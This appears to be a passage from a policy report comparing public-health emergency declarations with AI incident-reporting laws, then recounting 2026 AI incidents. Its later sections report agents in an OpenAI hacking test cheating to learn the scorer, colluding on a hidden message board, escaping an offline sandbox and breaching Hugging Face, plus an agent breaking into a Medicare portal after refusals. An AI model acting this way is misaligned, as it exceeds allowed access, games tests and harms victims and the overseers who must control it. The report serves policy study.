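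Pei, Kandula and Shaman did a similar study of the United States in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (2020). They fitted a model of infection and commuting to each county's reported cases and deaths, then moved the fall in transmission to an earlier date. In their May 2020 version, they estimated that starting interventions one week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 of the roughly 65,000 deaths reported by May 3, and starting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 54,000. They too assumed that people would have changed their behaviour as much on March 1 or March 8 as they did in the middle of the month, when the news was far worse.

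Both studies estimate the effect of earlier action, not of an earlier declaration. The earliest start date they consider for the US, March 1, came a month after the WHO declared a PHEIC and the US health secretary declared an emergency. By then, American officials had not acted on either declaration at the scale the studies consider.

### Slow detection or slow declaration?

Hoffman and Silverberg (2018), in *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses*, compared the time taken to detect an outbreak with the time then taken to declare an emergency. They studied the first three public health emergencies of international concern (PHEICs) that suited the comparison: H1N1 influenza in 2009, Ebola in West Africa, and Zika in 2015–16. Across the three outbreaks, detection took a total of 127 days and declaration another 241. For Zika alone, detection took 38 days and declaration another 64.

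They then compared the three cases with seven possible explanations. The cases were consistent with the world responding faster to new diseases, outside holiday periods, and when American citizens are infected, but not with it responding faster to more severe diseases. H1N1 was the mildest of the three and got the fastest declaration, when only three countries were affected, while Zika had reached 21 countries before the WHO declared a PHEIC, according to York University, where Hoffman teaches. In each case the declaration came within days of the first American infections.

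Three outbreaks are too few to choose between seven explanations, and Hoffman and Silverberg offer theirs as hypotheses for others to test. An American infection may matter because of American political influence, but also because it shows that a disease has crossed an ocean or gives a well-equipped laboratory a sample. The study also treats a declaration as the point at which the world mobilises, but COVID-19 later showed that the two need not coincide.

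### The pandemic bonds

Because committees hesitate, a fixed numerical threshold might seem preferable. The World Bank tried this in 2017 with its pandemic bonds, part of a scheme to get money quickly to poor countries during an epidemic. Investors bought $320 million of bonds and received high interest. If an epidemic met certain conditions, some or all of their money would go to the affected countries instead of being repaid. Related contracts brought the total cover to $425 million.

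The bonds would pay out for Ebola only if, among other conditions, the outbreak killed at least 250 people, and at least 20 in a second country. Congo passed 250 deaths before the end of 2018, but only a handful of infected people crossed into Uganda and died. The outbreak became the second-largest Ebola outbreak in history, and the bonds paid nothing. Officials gave Congo more than $60 million from a separate part of the scheme, where they could release cash at their discretion.

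For COVID-19, the World Bank's pandemic bonds couldn't pay until 12 weeks after the outbreak began, in late March 2020. The bonds' death thresholds had been met by then, since China had passed 250 deaths by the start of February and Iran had passed 20 by the end of that month. Cases in eligible countries also had to be growing fast enough, and the firm that checked the figures didn't confirm this until April 17, 78 days after the WHO declared an international public health emergency. The payment was about $196 million for 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each.

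The World Bank set these conditions because investors wanted figures that they could verify and that a government couldn't easily manipulate, and it would have had to pay them more interest under looser conditions. But Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Pandemic bonds* (2019) that the design held back money until an outbreak was already large, when early spending would have done more good. Nuclear action levels are fixed too, but a plant can reach one before anyone is hurt, whereas the bonds paid out only after a certain number of people had died, with deaths in two countries.

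### What early alarms have cost

In early 1976 a swine influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Scientists thought it resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. On March 24 President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccinations began in October, and about 45 million people received the vaccine. The virus never spread beyond the base. The government stopped the programme in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all.

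Neustadt and Fineberg reviewed the decision for the US health secretary in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They criticized officials for deciding in March both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone, not for taking the virus seriously. They thought the second decision could have waited while the government stored the vaccine and watched for cases elsewhere. Officials had considered this but feared that influenza would spread faster than they could distribute a stockpile. Still, they set no point at which a summer without cases would make them reconsider.

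The 2009 influenza pandemic was real, so declaring it wasn't a false alarm in the same sense. The WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern on April 25 and a pandemic on June 11, but most patients had a mild illness. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated less than a tenth of its population. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO and governments of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear, and journalists reported that some WHO advisers had financial ties to drug companies.

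In 2011, a review committee chaired by Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, but it criticised the WHO for having no consistent way to describe severity and for keeping its advisers' names secret. The WHO's earlier critics had also relied on a death toll that was far too low. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but Dawood and colleagues (2012) later estimated that the virus killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year.

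The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel lists the criticism among the reasons the WHO hesitated in 2014, so the criticism may have led to deaths. This harm differs from the one studied in tornado warnings, because the WHO became less willing to declare an emergency while the public kept listening.

Declaring can also hurt the country that reported the disease. During the West African Ebola epidemic, more than 40 countries imposed travel or trade measures beyond what the WHO recommended, which made it harder to bring in staff and supplies. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) argues that governments have a reason to hide outbreaks because other governments can't credibly promise not to close their borders. A declaration that provokes such measures may therefore make the next government slower to notify the WHO. The Ebola panel wanted the WHO to consider sanctions against countries that break the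 rules on trade and travel. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) replied that governments were unlikely to accept sanctions after the WHO and the affected countries had failed to meet their own obligations.

### How much harm comes from the declaration itself?

No study cited here isolates the effect of a PHEIC, and two recent outbreaks suggest the effect can be small. In Uganda in 2022, a related virus spread for about six weeks before anyone identified it, partly because most early patients went to private clinics with weak links to the national surveillance system. The WHO never declared a PHEIC, and the outbreak ended within four months of detection, after 142 confirmed and 22 probable cases.

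In the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak, a laboratory did not detect the virus until 20 days after the first known patient fell ill, according to *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*. The WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern within days of the detection, yet the outbreak killed thousands. Neither this virus nor the one in the Ugandan outbreak had an approved vaccine, but Uganda had a stronger health service and no war in the affected districts. Those differences probably mattered more than any WHO declaration.

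The Ebola epidemic in West Africa is the best case for blaming a late declaration, because much of the international response followed the declaration. But the response also followed the first infections of American aid workers and the virus's arrival in Lagos, both in July 2014, so nobody knows whether an earlier declaration would have brought the treatment beds to Sierra Leone sooner. For COVID-19, the eight-day delay that the Independent Panel identified was much shorter than the six weeks that many governments then let pass.

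Delay may do more harm under other laws than it did in these cases. Doctors in Congo could vaccinate people during the eleven months before the WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A late declaration matters more when the law requires one before anyone can act, as it did for the US Medicare and Medicaid waivers in 2020.

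## What must AI developers report now, and who can act on it?

None of the main AI laws provides for declaring an AI emergency, so no response under them has to wait for a declaration. Three American states and the European Union instead require developers to report certain incidents to a public authority, but what the authority can do next varies widely. California's emergency office can review a report and pass it on, while the European Commission can tell a company to take a model off the European market and fine it for refusing.

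### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, take effect on January 1, 2027. All three apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

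The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

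| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Must harm have occurred? | Clock starts | Deadline | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Yes, unless the model deceived its developer | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Review and forward the report; the Attorney General can seek a fine |
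| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Same as California | Same as California | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | As in California, and write further reporting rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Same as California | Same as California | The developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | As in California |
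| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Yes, though a breach of fundamental rights is enough | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | Demand documents, test the model, restrict or withdraw it, impose fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it | Serious incident, including stolen weights | Not for a serious cybersecurity breach | The company learns that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Same as Article 55 |
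| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Yes, though a breach of fundamental rights is enough | A causal link is likely; the outer limit runs from awareness | 2, 10 or 15 days | Take measures within seven days, including withdrawal or recall |

### The American definition

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same words. It can be any of four events:

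- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

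The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage apply only to catastrophic risk. A single injury must be reported if it results from stolen model weights or a loss of control. Even so, Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the law "sets a high bar". It also reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September how to widen the law.

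Deception is the only one of the four triggers that can apply before harm occurs, and it is narrow. It doesn't cover deception during a test designed to provoke it, or an agent that openly disobeys its instructions, however dangerous its actions. The developer must also interpret the model's behaviour, since one engineer may see deception in a log entry where another sees a software fault.

The 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger applies only when "a critical safety incident" poses a risk of death or serious injury. Suppose an agent takes over the controls of a chemical plant but hasn't yet hurt anyone or deceived its developer. On a literal reading, this isn't a critical safety incident, so the company has no duty to report it within 24 hours or at all. A court might read the clause more broadly, and most companies would surely call the police, but the law doesn't clearly require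 a report at the stage when it would do the most good.

### Fifteen days or 72 hours?

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law gives companies 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, and makes it harder for them to delay the start of that period.

Suppose a developer's engineers have logs at noon on a Monday showing that its agent caused an accident in which someone was hurt, but the company's lawyers take three weeks to agree that this was a critical safety incident. In Illinois, the reporting period starts when the company learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", so the report is due at noon that Thursday, even though the lawyers have not yet agreed. The reporting period for a nuclear plant also starts with the evidence. In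 California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the lawyers finished, and report 36 days after the engineers had the logs. New York's law lists both starting points, the company's own determination and the facts in its possession, but does not state which prevails.

The penalties for failing to report are small. In all three states, only a "large" frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under these laws. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could be fined. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for violations after the first, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

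### What state officials can do with a report

In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. Illinois also chose its emergency management agency, along with the Attorney General, while New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services. These officials must review every report from a developer and may forward it to other parts of government. They must also publish anonymous summaries each year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

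None of the three laws lets them enter a data centre, seize logs or order a company to stop a model. A governor could try to use a broadly worded state disaster law instead, but a judge might rule that it doesn't allow the governor's order.

The laws do give officials some information before an incident. Large developers must send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Officials may therefore learn that an unreleased model is dangerous, but quarterly summaries are too infrequent to alert them to an agent that has just escaped. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The auditors must check whether the company follows its published safety framework, but they don't have to monitor its models as they run.

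A state could stop receiving even the incident reports, because all three laws let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule once the state has designated one. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not.

### What Europe postponed

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

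- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition covers far more than the American one. If a recruitment system unlawfully rejects older applicants, for example, that can be a serious incident even though nobody is injured. But the outcome must already have happened, so a near miss doesn't count.

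Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone died, or two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil later investigation of the causes.

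It is unclear whether this duty binds anyone yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). The amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The tracking service Digital Policy Alert still lists the duty to report serious incidents as in force since August 2, 2026. The duty can be in force and still not bind anyone, because the postponed provisions include those that define the legal framework for high-risk systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Until those provisions apply, a company can argue that it has no high-risk system in the legal sense and therefore nothing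 to report.

Article 55, the duty that matters most for frontier developers, has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus didn't postpone it. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when it took effect. The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 since August 2, 2026.

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. A company that signed the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code counts both the theft of model weights and a model copying out its own weights as cybersecurity breaches. These deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that has read about a cyberattack but hasn't traced it to its own model has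 no deadline yet. After the first report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Reports under Article 55 go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it receives the serious incident reports about those systems. If a company's chatbot and the model behind it fail together, the AI Office should therefore see both reports. A national authority still supervises most businesses that build on another company's model, so in those cases the report on the system and the report on the model can go to different regulators.

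### Who else can raise an alarm?

An employee in California can report a danger to the authorities before the company has to. SB 53 protects employees who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, but the protection applies even if nobody has been hurt. An employee who has seen an agent take over the chemical plant's controls could therefore lawfully report it while the company had no duty to.

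The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Others, such as a salesperson who overhears a worrying conversation, must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report a violation of law and so is little help if the company broke none. If a protected employee's report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway.

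Large developers in California must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the employee who made a report every month and inform directors every quarter. Illinois has a similar requirement and lets employees use the Attorney General's workplace hotline. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, but the state's general labour law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

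Members of the public can report critical safety incidents in all three states. Officials must review developers' reports but can ignore those from the public. An outside researcher must explain why the incident qualifies, which means proving an injury or showing that a model deceived its developer, usually without access to the company's records.

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office opened an anonymous channel for them in November 2025. A business that builds on another company's model can complain to the AI Office that the company is breaking the rules. The AI Act also gives a formal role to a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the Commission selects.

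### From a qualified alert to an order

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the scientific panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU. The panel must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts, but it doesn't have to show that anyone has been harmed. This is the Act's clearest trigger for action before harm occurs, and the developer doesn't control it.

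An alert permits the Commission to act but doesn't oblige it to. The process can then run as follows:

1. The Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may demand documents and information from the developer.
2. The AI Office consults the Board and may evaluate the model itself. It can bring in independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
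3. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, the Commission may require the developer to reduce the risk.
4. The Commission may also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act expressly requires a completed evaluation before step 3 but not before step 4, so the Commission could arguably restrict a model before evaluating it. Article 93 calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

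These powers are far stronger than any in the American state laws, but they have three weaknesses in an emergency. First, nobody has a deadline for responding to an alert, so the Commission could spend weeks reviewing documents while a response became less effective every day. Second, the panel has no evidence from inside a company. It can ask the Commission to demand information, but it must justify the request, which is difficult if only the company knows something is wrong. Third, restricting a model's sale in the EU doesn't stop the company from running it on its own computers in Texas, even if an agent might be escaping from them.

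### China's emergency system

China has fitted AI into its existing emergency system instead of writing a separate incident law. In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a revised national emergency plan that includes AI security among the risks officials must prepare for. The plan sorts emergencies into four levels of severity: general, relatively major, major and especially major. Higher levels of government take charge of more severe emergencies. The plan doesn't specify what would make an AI incident "major", so officials would have to judge for themselves.

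TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, added technical guidance for generative AI services later that year. The guidance is voluntary. It uses the same four levels and divides the work into preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and review. It mostly covers services offered to the public, where incidents may involve illegal content or leaked data as well as attacks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* found that China's concrete mechanisms for preventing and warning of catastrophic AI incidents were still under development.

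China's binding duties come from other rules. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report cybersecurity incidents rated relatively major or above within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. The ratings depend on measures such as the number of people affected and the money lost. Under 2023 rules for generative AI, a provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can suspend the service if the violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. Officials can therefore act quickly against a public chatbot. The duties apply less clearly to an unreleased model that escapes its test environment without producing illegal content or causing measurable losses.

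### Who can halt a model inside a company?

Laws in America and Europe leave the first decision to the company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, the chief executive or a designee makes this decision. A group of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, and the board can reverse the decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware confirmed that the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the risk is within the framework's limits.

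Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The trust could eventually replace a board that ignored a danger, but it can't directly order engineers to switch off a model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 refers decisions to internal councils and names no single person.

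None of these frameworks lets a regulator or an outside expert overrule the company. SB 53 makes them partly enforceable, since a large developer must publish a framework and follow it, and California's Attorney General can seek a fine if it doesn't. But the company writes the framework and can change it, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents, but not to name the person who may stop a model.

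The published frameworks also mainly cover whether to train, release or keep using a model, decisions that executives can consider for days. An AI company's internal procedures may name an equivalent of the nuclear shift manager, but outsiders can't check whether an engineer who sees an agent escaping at 3 a.m. is allowed to stop it or must first wake an executive.

### Stolen weights and no known victim

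On Monday, April 5, 2027, a company in San Francisco discovers that a thief has copied the weights of its best model. Nobody knows who the thief is, and there is no sign that anyone has used the copy. The company sells the model in America and Europe and has signed the EU code.

The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois don't require the company to report the theft, because nobody has died or been injured. The company may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it can stay silent. If its shares trade on an American exchange and it decides the theft is material, it must tell investors within four business days of deciding so. It would probably call the FBI anyway, since it wants the thief caught, but it could choose when to call and how much to say.

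Under the EU code, the company must report the theft to the AI Office by Saturday, April 10. A company that hadn't signed the code might argue that it had nothing to report, because Article 3(49) doesn't mention theft and no listed harm has occurred. The Commission could answer that stealing the weights is serious harm to property, and it isn't clear who would win.

The AI Office now has the report but little useful power. It can examine the company's security and restrict the company's own sales of the model, but restricting sales wouldn't affect the stolen copy. Police and cloud companies, possibly outside Europe, would have to find the thief and shut down rented computers. California's emergency office could warn hospitals and utilities to expect an attack, but it may not know about the theft, because the AI Act doesn't require the Commission to tell it. One of the company's security staff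 could tell California's Attorney General if the employee's job covers such risks and the theft appears to pose a specific and substantial danger.

On May 3 the thief uses the model to attack a clinic's computers, and a patient is injured. The company learns the same day that its model was involved. It must report to New York and Illinois by May 6 and to California by May 18, which is 43 days after it discovered the theft. If more patients are in imminent danger, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. SB 53 lets California's emergency office review and forward the report, but not order anyone to do anything.

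## How quickly were the AI incidents of 2026 recognised and reported?

In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computers, mostly while their developers were testing or training them. The break-ins caused no known injuries, so the reporting laws mostly didn't apply. Victims and governments depended on what each developer noticed and chose to tell them. The July breach of Hugging Face is the best documented, because both companies involved have published detailed accounts.

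### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. Tens of thousands of agents worked on the exercises in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Some of the exercises were impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and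 the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

The agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on July 11, a Saturday. By July 13 they had taken credentials, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 26. They went from running code on a single machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A company that needed a day to confirm an alarm would have been too late to prevent much of this.

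Hugging Face itself discovered the attack, using software that sorts security alerts with AI. It cut off the agents' access on July 13, according to the blogger Dubach's summary of the company's later timeline. Hugging Face has since changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company's investigators first sent the attacker's commands to commercial AI models for analysis, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The investigators then ran a freely available model on their own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. They reported the attack to law enforcement but still didn't know whose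 agents had carried it out.

OpenAI didn't know either, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. Agents gained further access to those systems in the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

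On July 20 the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It also told OpenAI that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's records of the attack. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was when OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

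OpenAI took nine days from the first entry to recognise what its agents had done, and it needed evidence from Hugging Face, the victim, to do so. Each company held part of the proof, and they put it together in a single exchange. Hugging Face's public notice may not have made much difference, since OpenAI would probably have called about the credentials anyway.

### Three earlier warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before July 11:

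| Date | Who saw it | What they saw | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 or thereabouts | An internal team | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes none |
| June 27 | On-call staff, after an automatic alert | Agents in an ExploitGym test probing the research network and exchanging messages through shared software | The staff advised that the test needn't stop |
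| July 5 | Incident responders, after the shared software failed | Someone or something had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and let hacking tests resume on July 7 |

The first warning came more than six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, the second two weeks before and the third six days before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of the signs could have prompted an earlier response.

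The June 27 decision is the hardest to defend. The on-call staff had correctly identified the message board and linked it to ExploitGym. Yet eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that the board existed or what the messages meant.

Stopping an internal test is far less disruptive than withdrawing a product from customers, so even a small chance of a breach would have justified a pause. The staff probably underestimated the danger rather than judging a pause too disruptive. But they may have seen many similar episodes that were harmless. OpenAI says that models often cheat in training, usually by finding answers on public websites, but it doesn't say in its report how many alerts were false alarms.

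OpenAI did promptly report the software flaw that the agents had used, telling the maker of the shared software on July 6, a day after the responders discovered the takeover. Security teams have long had a routine for reporting flaws to software makers, but they had no comparable routine for dealing with agents that cooperated without permission.

Almost everything known about these warnings comes from OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI limited their inquiry to events between June 26 and July 13, and the inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR says any important removals are marked.

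METR had so much data that it had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and it couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions. It stands by its conclusions about the agents' behaviour, but it didn't examine why staff let the test continue.

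METR's team arrived on July 29, eight days after OpenAI's announcement. According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, possibly starting with narrower investigations that could establish basic facts sooner. Those early facts would be the most useful to anyone deciding whether to declare an emergency.

### The Medicare portal

The review that followed the Hugging Face breach uncovered an earlier breach. In June, OpenAI had given an internal agent a research question about public spending on medicines. The agent requested data from an Australian government website, was repeatedly refused, and found a way into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health-insurance scheme. It retrieved unpublished statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

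Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the breach to June 18, which was already June 19 in Canberra. OpenAI discovered it on August 11, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), and notified the government on September 10. Nobody seems to have known about the breach for the first 54 of those 84 days, and OpenAI knew about it for the remaining 30 before notifying the government.

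OpenAI attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported. When it did write, it sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, keeps for tips from the public. Emails and text messages tabled in parliament on November 23 show what happened next, as described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

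- **September 10, 2:42 a.m.:** OpenAI's email arrives.
- **September 11, 2:12 p.m.:** Security staff find it during a daily check of the inbox.
- **September 14:** After the weekend, they begin to check whether the flaw is real.
- **September 15:** They confirm it, rate the impact as low, inform the national signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline.
- **September 19:** The offices of the prime minister and other ministers learn of the breach, as do the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

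The portal stayed online for 35 days after OpenAI discovered the breach. Another attacker could have used the same flaw during that time, so the delay was risky even though the agent had done little harm.

The government's delays had much the same cause as OpenAI's. When a minister's adviser asked on September 19 whether the agency had contacted the AI Safety Institute, the agency's security chief replied that his team had focused on verifying and fixing the problem first. He had also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, two weeks after the email. He called it unacceptable, and his deputy, Richard Marles, described its impact as relatively minor. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia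 to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited to understand more of the facts. It had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. Services Australia had logs of the activity on its portal but had noticed nothing for 12 weeks.

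OpenAI has become faster, at least in one case. Kwon told the committee that staff now monitor models in real time during tests, and that this allowed OpenAI to inform the state government of New South Wales of another case of unauthorised access within 48 hours. In November the federal government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare case, including one to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government published the recommendations but not the findings. Outsiders therefore can't see how it explains its delays.

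### The other incidents

Anthropic also searched its records after the Hugging Face breach. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said that the company had checked hundreds of millions of records and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, and that it would report any such case within days.

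Google's case is the least documented. In May its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to a Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. Google confirmed the incident in September. The article calls it the first known case of its kind, but at least one of Anthropic's incidents happened earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was much quicker, reporting unsanctioned behaviour by agents within days of the July test runs in which it occurred. The institute does not build or sell the models, so it had less reason to wait, and it was examining recent tests rather than months of old records.

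Outsiders disclosed one incident before OpenAI did. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. They published their findings on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't fully answer the accusation about executives.

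| Incident | From event to recognition by the developer or tester | From recognition to telling the victim | From event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9 days, July 11–20 | Same day | 5 days by the victim; 10 by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 54 days, June 18 to August 11 | 30 days, to September 10 | 98 days, to September 24 |
| New South Wales (OpenAI) | Unknown | Victim told within 48 hours; starting point unclear | Unknown |
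| German wiki (OpenAI) | Unknown; staff reportedly knew weeks before September 5 | Unknown | Unknown; researchers published on September 4 |
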